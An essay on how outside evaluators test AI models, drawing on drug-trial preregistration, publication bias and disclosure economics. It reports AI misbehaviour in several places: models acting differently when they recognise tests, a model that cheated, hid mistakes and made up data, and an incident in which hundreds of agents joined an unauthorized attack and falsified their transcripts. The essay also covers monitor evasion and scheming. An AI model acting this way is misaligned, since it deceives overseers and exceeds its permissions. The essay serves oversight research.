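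The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in use. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) attached portable measuring equipment to the cars and drove them over planned routes that represented typical American driving conditions. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, which allowed a comparison between road and laboratory results.

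The road tests gave very different results from official certification. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other at 5 to 20 times. The EPA issued its violation notice in September 2015, 16 months after the team's report. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the project at about $69,000, far less than the cost of designing a car.

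An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody programmed it to. Developers train models on large numbers of artificial tasks, and a model can learn what those tasks have in common, such as a suspiciously tidy scenario or a hint that its answer will be scored. It may then behave more carefully when those signs are present. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, though that doesn't establish that this changed Sol's behaviour. Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, but an AI developer could submit a model with a similar property in good faith and be surprised when it behaved differently in use.

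The researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars in ordinary use, which they could do because the cars were on sale. Outside evaluators cannot observe an unreleased model at work inside a company unless the company lets them. METR acknowledged this limit in its Sol report, warning that future models might become better at evading the developer's monitoring. A traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, METR said, because the evaluator would need deep access to internal systems.

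### Fixing the tests in advance

Medicine's main defence against choosing among results is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record, before a trial begins, what they will measure and how they will judge it. They name a primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. If they measure a drug's effect on deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other things, they can't later present the one that improved as the purpose of the trial.

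The temptation to choose tests by their results is considerable. Suppose a drug has no effect on any of 14 unrelated outcomes, and each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is about 30%.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were publicly registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

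In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. Without a declared primary outcome, they might have claimed success in almost half of the later trials, close to the rate for the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. They found that the use of placebos had barely changed, so the drop isn't explained by a shift to comparing drugs with effective treatments, which would have made a benefit harder to show. Commercial sponsorship didn't explain it either. They could not rule out better routine care, which leaves a new treatment less room to improve on it. The agency had also become more involved in running its trials. Since every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed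 at about the same time.

Evidence from psychology is less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered studies with similar ones that were not preregistered, and found that the preregistered studies had neither a smaller share of positive results nor smaller effects. They also had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, so a rise in true positives may have hidden a fall in false ones. Preregistration probably reduces selective reporting, but its effect is unlikely to be as large everywhere as the heart-disease figures suggest.

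It also works only if somebody compares the plan with the report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of them (87%) they found discrepancies that the researchers should have declared. The researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge anyone's motives, but they cite earlier research in which such switches helped to produce significant results in half the trials checked.

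The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but Goldacre and colleagues had found that this took between one and seven hours per trial. Registration had not stopped researchers from changing their outcomes, but it did allow an outsider to catch them, and it makes it easier to notice when a trial is never published.

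A similar plan for an AI evaluation could state the model version, the tests, the number of attempts, the tools, the scoring rule, the threshold and when testing will end. For Sol, the plan would have had to state how METR would treat cheating. The evaluator could still keep the test questions secret, as SecureBio does with some of its tasks.

Preregistration does little to stop a developer from choosing favorable tests before there are any results. A developer that expects its model to deceive people can register a thorough plan that tests only the model's knowledge of biology, and the evaluator can follow that plan exactly. Readers can at least see what the plan leaves out. To get the missing tests included, someone other than the developer must have a say in what is tested, and whether they do depends on their agreement with the developer.

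### Making room for surprises

Fixed plans can also make evaluators miss things. The editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* made this objection to the COMPare project, writing that preregistration is "not an altar at which to worship", because the original measures sometimes turn out to be poor. The objection has more force in AI, where new models can do things that nobody thought to test. METR set out to measure how long a task Sol could complete, but also found that Sol cheated more than any earlier public model, which was at least as useful to know. An evaluator following a rigid plan might have recorded a series of failures without investigating them.

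Goldacre and colleagues replied that the reporting rules allow researchers to change their outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change. They followed this rule themselves at the end of the project, when they added two measures that were not in their original plan and identified them as additions. AI evaluators could likewise run their planned tests, explore whatever looks interesting and label the two sets of results separately.

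There is some evidence that planning in advance need not make research less inventive. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports, papers whose plans a journal reviews before the results exist, with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The comparison included only 29 registered reports, and researchers who choose this format may be unusually careful anyway.

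How much readers should trust an exploratory result depends on the claim. One conversation in which a model helps to plan an attack proves that the model can do so, however many others the evaluator tried first. But readers need to know the total number of attempts to judge a claim about how often the model helps. They also need it to judge a claim that the model never helps, which is usually the claim a developer would like to make.

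An evaluator that expects danger can also choose tests that support its view, for instance by trying hundreds of scenarios and describing the most alarming one as typical. It can guard against this by writing down the new test and a scoring rule, then repeating the test on fresh scenarios, but this takes time. SecureBio had four working days with Astra, and an evaluator that finds something surprising on the last day can only publish it as unconfirmed.

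## Withholding unfavourable results

Even a well-planned and fairly scored evaluation does the public no good if the developer withholds the result. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. The developer might announce that the evaluator tested the model but leave out what it found. Readers would still know that a result exists, and a journalist or regulator could ask for it. If neither the developer nor the evaluator mentions the test, outsiders don't know there is a result to ask for.

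The developer could also let a report appear but remove the evidence, replacing pages of scores and transcripts with a remark that the model has "some capability" in biology. Or it could publish everything a month after launch, too late for the finding to affect the decision to release the model.

A developer that suspects biologists would find a problem can choose not to invite them to test its model. It then has no result to withhold, but the public knows no more than if it had hidden one. Its own staff, who might have fixed the problem, don't learn about it either.

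Some secrecy is legitimate. The transcripts in this example could help a real attacker, so the evaluator shouldn't publish them. A report can usually leave out such details and keep its conclusion. SecureBio didn't need to publish its biology questions to report how GPT-5.5 did on them. Seeing a missing score might change a reader's mind about how dangerous the model is, but seeing the questions probably wouldn't. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is a harder case, because attackers can learn which product to try from even a vague warning. Evaluators can reasonably delay publication while the developer fixes the fault, but not for long after that.

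### Why silence should look bad

Economists have a well-known argument that withholding unfavourable information shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed it independently for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product, so a salesman with good news has a reason to share it.

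Suppose a test gives a model a safety score from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), with each score equally likely. Readers know the developer has the result. The developer can't lie about the score but can withhold it.

If every developer said nothing, readers would assume that a silent developer had the average score, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 therefore gains by publishing. Readers then know that a silent developer has a 1, 2 or 3, and they assume it has a 2 on average, so a developer with a 3 gains by publishing too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so a developer with a 2 also publishes. Only the 1s stay hidden, and readers correctly treat silence as a 1. Economists call this process unravelling. If AI developers were in this position, nobody would need to force them to publish.

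### When there may have been no test

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that the argument can fail because a manager who says nothing may have nothing to report. Suppose there is a 40% chance that no test took place, and a developer that ran no test can't prove it. If readers knew a model was untested, they would value it at 3, the average, because they would have no reason to think it better or worse. But when a developer reports no result, readers can't tell whether the model is untested or got a bad score.

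If developers hide scores of 1 and 2, then 40% of all developers are silent because they ran no test. Another 24% (two-fifths of the remaining 60%) are silent because they are hiding a score, which averages 1.5. Readers should therefore value silence at

(0.40 × 3 + 0.24 × 1.5) / (0.40 + 0.24) ≈ 2.44.

A developer with a score of 2 now does better by withholding it, while one with a score of 3 still does better by publishing. Unravelling therefore stops at 3, and scores of 1 and 2 stay hidden.

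How much this uncertainty protects bad results depends on the chance that no test took place. If that chance is below one in six, a developer whose model scored 2 publishes the result, and only scores of 1 stay hidden. The uncertainty also hurts developers that ran no test, because readers value their models at 2.44 instead of 3.

Announcing that a test is taking place is useful even if the result has to stay secret. Readers who know about the test can be suspicious if the score is withheld without a good reason. Regulators and company directors know what to ask for, and researchers can count the unpublished results. The developer has to announce the test before anyone knows the result, because otherwise it could announce only the tests that went well.

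Announcing every test weakens a developer's reason to run one. In Dye's situation, when tests are secret, readers value a model at 2.44 on average if its developer publishes no score, whether it skipped the test or hid a bad result. A developer that tests can expect an average of about 3.4, because it publishes the good scores, so it has a good reason to test. Once every test is public, it can expect 3 on average whether it tests or not, and a cautious company may prefer not to find out. Public announcements therefore work better if someone can also require the tests.

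### Why AI developers can stay silent

Dye's objection applies strongly to AI because developers run many tests in-house and outsiders have no complete list of them. Outside evaluations may also stay private.

Readers also have to notice that a result is missing, and many people who use a chatbot will never open its system card. Suppose half of all readers ignore the omission and assume a score of 3, while the other half infer that the missing score is a 1 or a 2. Readers then assume a score of 2.25 on average, so a developer with a 2 will hide it even though everyone knows that it ran a test.

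Publishing a detailed report also takes staff time and may reveal trade secrets. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 1.2 points, a developer with a score of 2 has 0.8 left after publishing. It would do better to say nothing, even if readers treated its silence as a score of 1.

The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes an exception, in which a firm stays quiet because it is unsure what its audience wants. AI developers face the same problem with results such as Sol's time horizon, because programmers may want a high figure and regulators a low one.

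Selective testing also weakens the argument. Readers who expect developers to pick their best scores will discount any published score, so a developer that scored 4 without selective testing gains less by publishing that result.

### Antidepressant trials in two sets of records

Researchers can rarely measure withholding because they can't see what is missing. Drug trials are an exception. If a company intends to use a trial to support an application to sell a drug, it must register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The company specifies its methods in advance and later submits the results, including raw data that the agency's statisticians analyse for themselves. The FDA therefore knew about trials that doctors had never heard of.

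*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with articles in medical journals. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

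| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared to be positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the main planned result had not been statistically significant. Nine of these articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one. Preregistration lets readers detect this kind of switch.

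The missing trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. This came to 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs still worked better than placebo on average, but doctors who relied on the journals would have overestimated the benefit.

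Unpublished trials had a median of 146 patients, compared with 153 for published ones, so journals were probably not just rejecting small studies. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles, journals had rejected them, or both. This limits the study as evidence about motive, but the missing results would mislead doctors in the same way whatever the cause.

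In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of the unsuccessful trials by the follow-up's count, which differs slightly from the original paper's. The journals exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the team included only a narrower range of doses.

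Six of the newer trials were never published, and five of those tested a single drug, vilazodone. Two unsuccessful trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, were published only in a combined article. That article didn't use the planned method to account for patients who had dropped out, and the method it used instead produced a significant result. The makers of the other two drugs reported everything accurately. With so few drugs, one company's behaviour can shift the averages a good deal.

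The follow-up also lists each trial's public registry number, if it had one. All eight unsuccessful trials with a number were published in journals, six of them accurately. Only one of the seven without a number was published. This is what we would expect if Dye is right, since a company can't pretend that a registered trial never happened. But the unregistered trials may be older, from a time when companies expected less scrutiny. Turner and colleagues think new rules played a major role in the improvement, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have caused much of it anyway.

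### Duties to register trials and post results

The United States introduced these rules in stages. A 1997 law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in 2000, but it covered few trials. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. A 2007 law then required sponsors, the organisations in charge of trials, to register nearly all trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices after the earliest phase. It also required many of them to post their results there, whether or not a journal published them. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. They normally have a year after collecting the main data to post results, and can face fines of $10,000 a day if they don't.

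The law appears to have worked well for drugs that reached the market. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 trials behind 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Sponsors registered 64% of the trials that were too early for the law to cover, and posted results for 10% of them. They did both for every trial the law covered. Positive trials were about one and a half times as likely as others to be published in a journal before the law, but afterwards every trial was published.

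Compliance was much worse across medicine. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, looked at 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and at any time for 64%, and on-time reporting had not improved since July 2018. The two studies are compatible because Zou and colleagues included only trials that supported approved drugs. The sponsors of those trials needed the FDA's approval and were already sending the agency their results. DeVito and colleagues also counted trials run by universities, hospitals and government bodies, many of which had no product to sell.

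Detailed rules on which trials the law covered took effect only in 2017, a decade after Congress passed it, and the FDA has rarely enforced it. Wicks and Clissold (2026) report in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that, by April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues cite a public tracker's estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines.

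In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Its analysis suggests that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be legally required to report results still had none on the register (FDA, 2026). FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write about FDA law, think most lapses have more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist.

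DeVito and colleagues' data offer some support for each explanation. Companies were more likely than universities to post results on time, and trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% posted on time. A government agency has no share price to protect, so its poor record suggests disorganisation. But companies were less likely than other sponsors to ever post a result once it was overdue, as one would expect if some were withholding unfavourable results.

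Posted results also need checking. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the register and the journal article in 74% of late-stage trials in leading journals. Still, outsiders could measure all these failures because the register listed the trials, whereas doing the same for antidepressants in the 1990s would have required the FDA's private files.

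### AI safety reports that came late or not at all

AI developers' disclosure commitments have mostly been voluntary. In July 2023, several companies committed at the White House to publishing reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones. In May 2024, a wider group promised at a summit in Seoul to be transparent about their risk assessments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Google had not published a safety report with the model, and that critics considered this a breach of its public commitments. Google published a six-page model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April, about three weeks after launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's information on safety tests "meager".

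Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its commitments. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the company publishes one detailed technical report per model family and would publish the next once the 2.5 series was "generally available". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) adds that Google doesn't publish such reports for models it considers experimental.

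This policy would be reasonable for a prototype that only a few testers could use, since a developer might fairly want to report on the finished version. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in public use, and its possible dangers did not depend on whether Google called it a preview. A developer that chooses the label can also choose when its promise to report takes effect. The episode is good evidence that Google published late, but not that it was hiding a bad result.

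Google has since become quicker at publishing model cards, at least for some models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day of the model's release, so the card must have been available by then.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*, a copy of a Fortune article, says that the company did not answer questions about whether one existed or would follow. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. After his statement, readers knew that a test had taken place, so by Grossman and Milgrom's argument they could treat the missing scores as a sign of bad results. Hendrycks did not explain the omission, and xAI may have been disorganised or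 unconcerned rather than worried by the results.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved unexpectedly. The Russian-language news site The Insider (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its disclosures had been sporadic and less frequent than they should have been. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. In another incident, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models had hidden their mistakes and made up missing historical data. Sol's users learned this only after its release, although METR had warned in June that the model often cheated.

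OpenAI said it would now report straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets these deadlines, but only for incidents they know about. OpenAI decides which incidents qualify, and the process covers unexpected behaviour rather than every evaluation result.

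Unfavourable results are sometimes published. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks much more often than OpenAI's two earlier models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). This is better evidence of the institute's independence than its criticism of scheming research, because the finding concerned a named company's new flagship product. However, the study appeared 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the public could not consider it before the release.

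The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision first, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. After that report, silence about the reason would have looked bad. Jain gave the general reason but no scores. The admission also did OpenAI less harm than it would have if the model had already been on sale.

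### Counting unpublished evaluations

The largest count of missing AI safety results concerns China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, nine of which had results available by launch, and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The firm gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so the count can't show that Chinese companies are more secretive than American ones.

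SemiAnalysis counted releases rather than tests. A developer that published no result may have tested the model and hidden the outcome, tested it and not written it up, or not tested it. The count therefore shows how little the public knows about these models, but not how many bad results the developers withheld. It also doesn't separate outside evaluations from in-house ones.

Even where developers hide bad scores, silence is weak evidence against any one of them. In the example with a 40% chance of no test, 64 of every 100 developers are silent, but only 24 of those are hiding a bad score, so accusing a silent developer of suppression would be wrong more often than right.

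To measure how often outside evaluations go unpublished, researchers would need a list that records each evaluation when it begins, like the one Turner and colleagues found in the FDA's files. METR's list of its own reports can't be used for this because it leaves out any test that never led to a report. Evaluators could compile a fuller list together if their contracts let them reveal that a test took place.

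## Access: what an evaluator has to see

An evaluator can only report what it was able to see. If a developer lets outsiders question a model but keeps the training records private, their report can be honest and still leave out how the model came to behave as it does. There are at least five kinds of access, and a developer can grant one without the others.

| What the evaluator sees | A claim it can check | A claim it can't check |
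|---|---|---|
| Answers to its own queries | The model refused these 3,000 harmful requests | No request would get a harmful answer |
| Internal reasoning and weights | A little extra training brings back dangerous knowledge | The model never deceived anyone earlier in training |
| Training data and intermediate checkpoints | A faulty scoring program rewarded cheating | The model behaves well on employees' real work |
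| Records of internal use | An agent exceeded its permissions in a logged session | Managers took the resulting alarm seriously |
| Documents, staff and informal communication | The developer knew of a warning and carried on | The model has no fault that the staff missed |

An evaluator can prove that a problem exists by querying a model, but can't rule one out that way. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, because 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05. A product that handles a million similar requests a day could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers daily. This estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their requests at random.

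Training data can help explain where a behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for incidents like the one under investigation, and suggests removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Records of internal use matter because employees may work with a model long before the public can, and some models may never be released. Documents and conversations with staff show what the developer knew and did. They also help counter selective testing, because an evaluator that can read the developer's own results will notice which tests it was not asked to repeat.

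### Why queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for giving auditors more than query access. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading private models had relied on queries and limited documentation, which the paper calls "black-box" access. "White-box" access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the values it computes from them while producing an answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers context such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

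In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With query access alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't easily pander to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations without pandering, though the classifier might also fail because it is too crude. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

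White-box access also allows fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model a little further. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An evaluator who can only query the model might conclude that it lacked dangerous knowledge when it had only been trained to refuse.

Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but the technical argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because many of the methods the paper describes cannot run without access to a model's internals. The paper's more modest conclusion is that every audit should state what access the auditors had, which would be useful even if developers granted no more access.

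*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

Behavioural tests have become weaker evidence of how models behave in practice since 2024, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. More queries of the same kind wouldn't help, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access. An evaluator that can inspect a model's internals has some chance of noticing when the model has recognised a test, although nobody can yet do this reliably.

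### Looking before the final checkpoint

Even full access to a finished model may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals misusing a public model, but argues that developers should stop treating undeployed models as completely safe and test for dangerous capabilities earlier.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint can catch a scheming model if the model misbehaves visibly or if people can understand its reasoning, but not if the model is good at hiding and its reasoning is opaque. Both traits may develop during training, so an earlier checkpoint might scheme clumsily or in plain language. Testing earlier checkpoints doesn't help if the scheming is never visible at any stage.

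Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- Checkpoint evaluations, in which outsiders test saved versions from the middle of training. The developer can run the tests itself and return the results, or let the evaluator explore.
- Data inspections, which examine the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model.
- Process reviews, in which the developer shares a log of what went wrong in training and how it responded.

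Process reviews can show how often a developer retrained a model in response to a warning sign. Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning during training and adds examples of nicer-looking reasoning until the alarming reasoning no longer appears. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty rounds the developer may have taught the model to pass the check without removing the cause. The final test results would look the same whether or not the cause was removed, and only the training log would show how many rounds there had been.

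Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge outside experiments. It also plans to sell or otherwise carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in showing that they are necessary. Still, the assessments could run alongside training and so shouldn't delay a release, which makes it easier to find out whether Apollo is right.

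In September 2026, Apollo Research applied the argument to the Hugging Face incident. Apollo said that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders would therefore need to work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

The details of the incident mostly support Apollo. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production, so a test of a release candidate would have missed them. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June and found to cheat unusually often. That finding was a useful warning, but the test had not revealed what hundreds of agents might do together. Apollo's evidence supports examining internal models more strongly than it supports having a permanent team inside the company, since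 OpenAI could in principle have sent the research model to an outside evaluator.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The agents had been attempting a set of hacking tasks, some of them impossible, when they began looking for ways to cheat. On 29 July, about two weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as a contractor. OpenAI did not pay the three investigators but gave them model use that they valued at about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in enough detail to show how it affected the findings.

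The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

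The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. It started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. When the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the full set arrived late on the last day. The team wrote in its first draft that it couldn't reach confident conclusions.

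On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of further data that would show whether they had seen everything relevant. They were willing to go ahead without the data if the report stated the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

On the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the agents for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15, then repeated the search on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators could check the transcripts because the message board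 was a second record of the same events, much as the FDA's files were for the researchers who counted missing antidepressant trials.

OpenAI invited them back again for 15 and 16 August and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. They repeated the check and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them. They estimated they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

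The extra visits changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and it found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. It also discovered that a term it had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. The team concluded in its final report that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. A search of the transcripts found a handful of agents that had considered alerting a human but none that had done so.

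The team still couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team thought it was unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but couldn't rule this out.

The three investigators had six days and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was too much for them to read. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The Sol agents also often accepted the attacking agents' view of events, so the report may be too favorable to the attackers. Sol itself had taken part in the attack.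 The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them about the evidence, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. But without AI help the team couldn't have done the work in anywhere near the time it had. Access to a million records is much less useful to an evaluator with only six days to study them. The team's speed also depended on OpenAI, which raised the limit on how much text the team's agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute.

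OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It let the team publish 30 of the more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The team also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. The report appeared on 26 August alongside OpenAI's account, which the investigators had not seen beforehand.

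They also say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, but readers can't tell how much it mattered without seeing the earlier drafts.

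The investigation is good evidence that evaluators need to be able to ask for more data and check whether they have all of it. It is weaker evidence that voluntary access works. OpenAI supplied the missing transcripts, but the investigators could not have forced it to, and it may have been encouraged by the prospect of a report that most of the activity was missing.

### The developers' case for limits

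The most serious objection to deep access is security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access is another route by which the weights could be stolen. A model can also act beyond the intended boundaries of an outside test, and OpenAI disclosed that two external testing partners had found such incidents with its models. Some outside tests deliberately use weaker safeguards, so an evaluator needs strong security of its own.

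Casper and colleagues reply that outsiders can work with a model's internals without taking a copy. The developer can run the outsiders' experiments on its own computers and return the results, or let the outsiders work in a secure room on its premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. An outsider needn't be a greater risk than an employee, because developers regularly recruit one another's researchers, who take what they know with them.

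If all the work stays on the developer's computers, the developer could see the evaluators' secret test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements must protect both sides' secrets.

A developer can't let an evaluator browse customers' private conversations simply because they might reveal something about the model. Customer privacy is a good reason to remove names from those conversations or withhold them, but it hardly applies to training checkpoints or the model's work for the developer's own staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter already makes an exception for customers' data.

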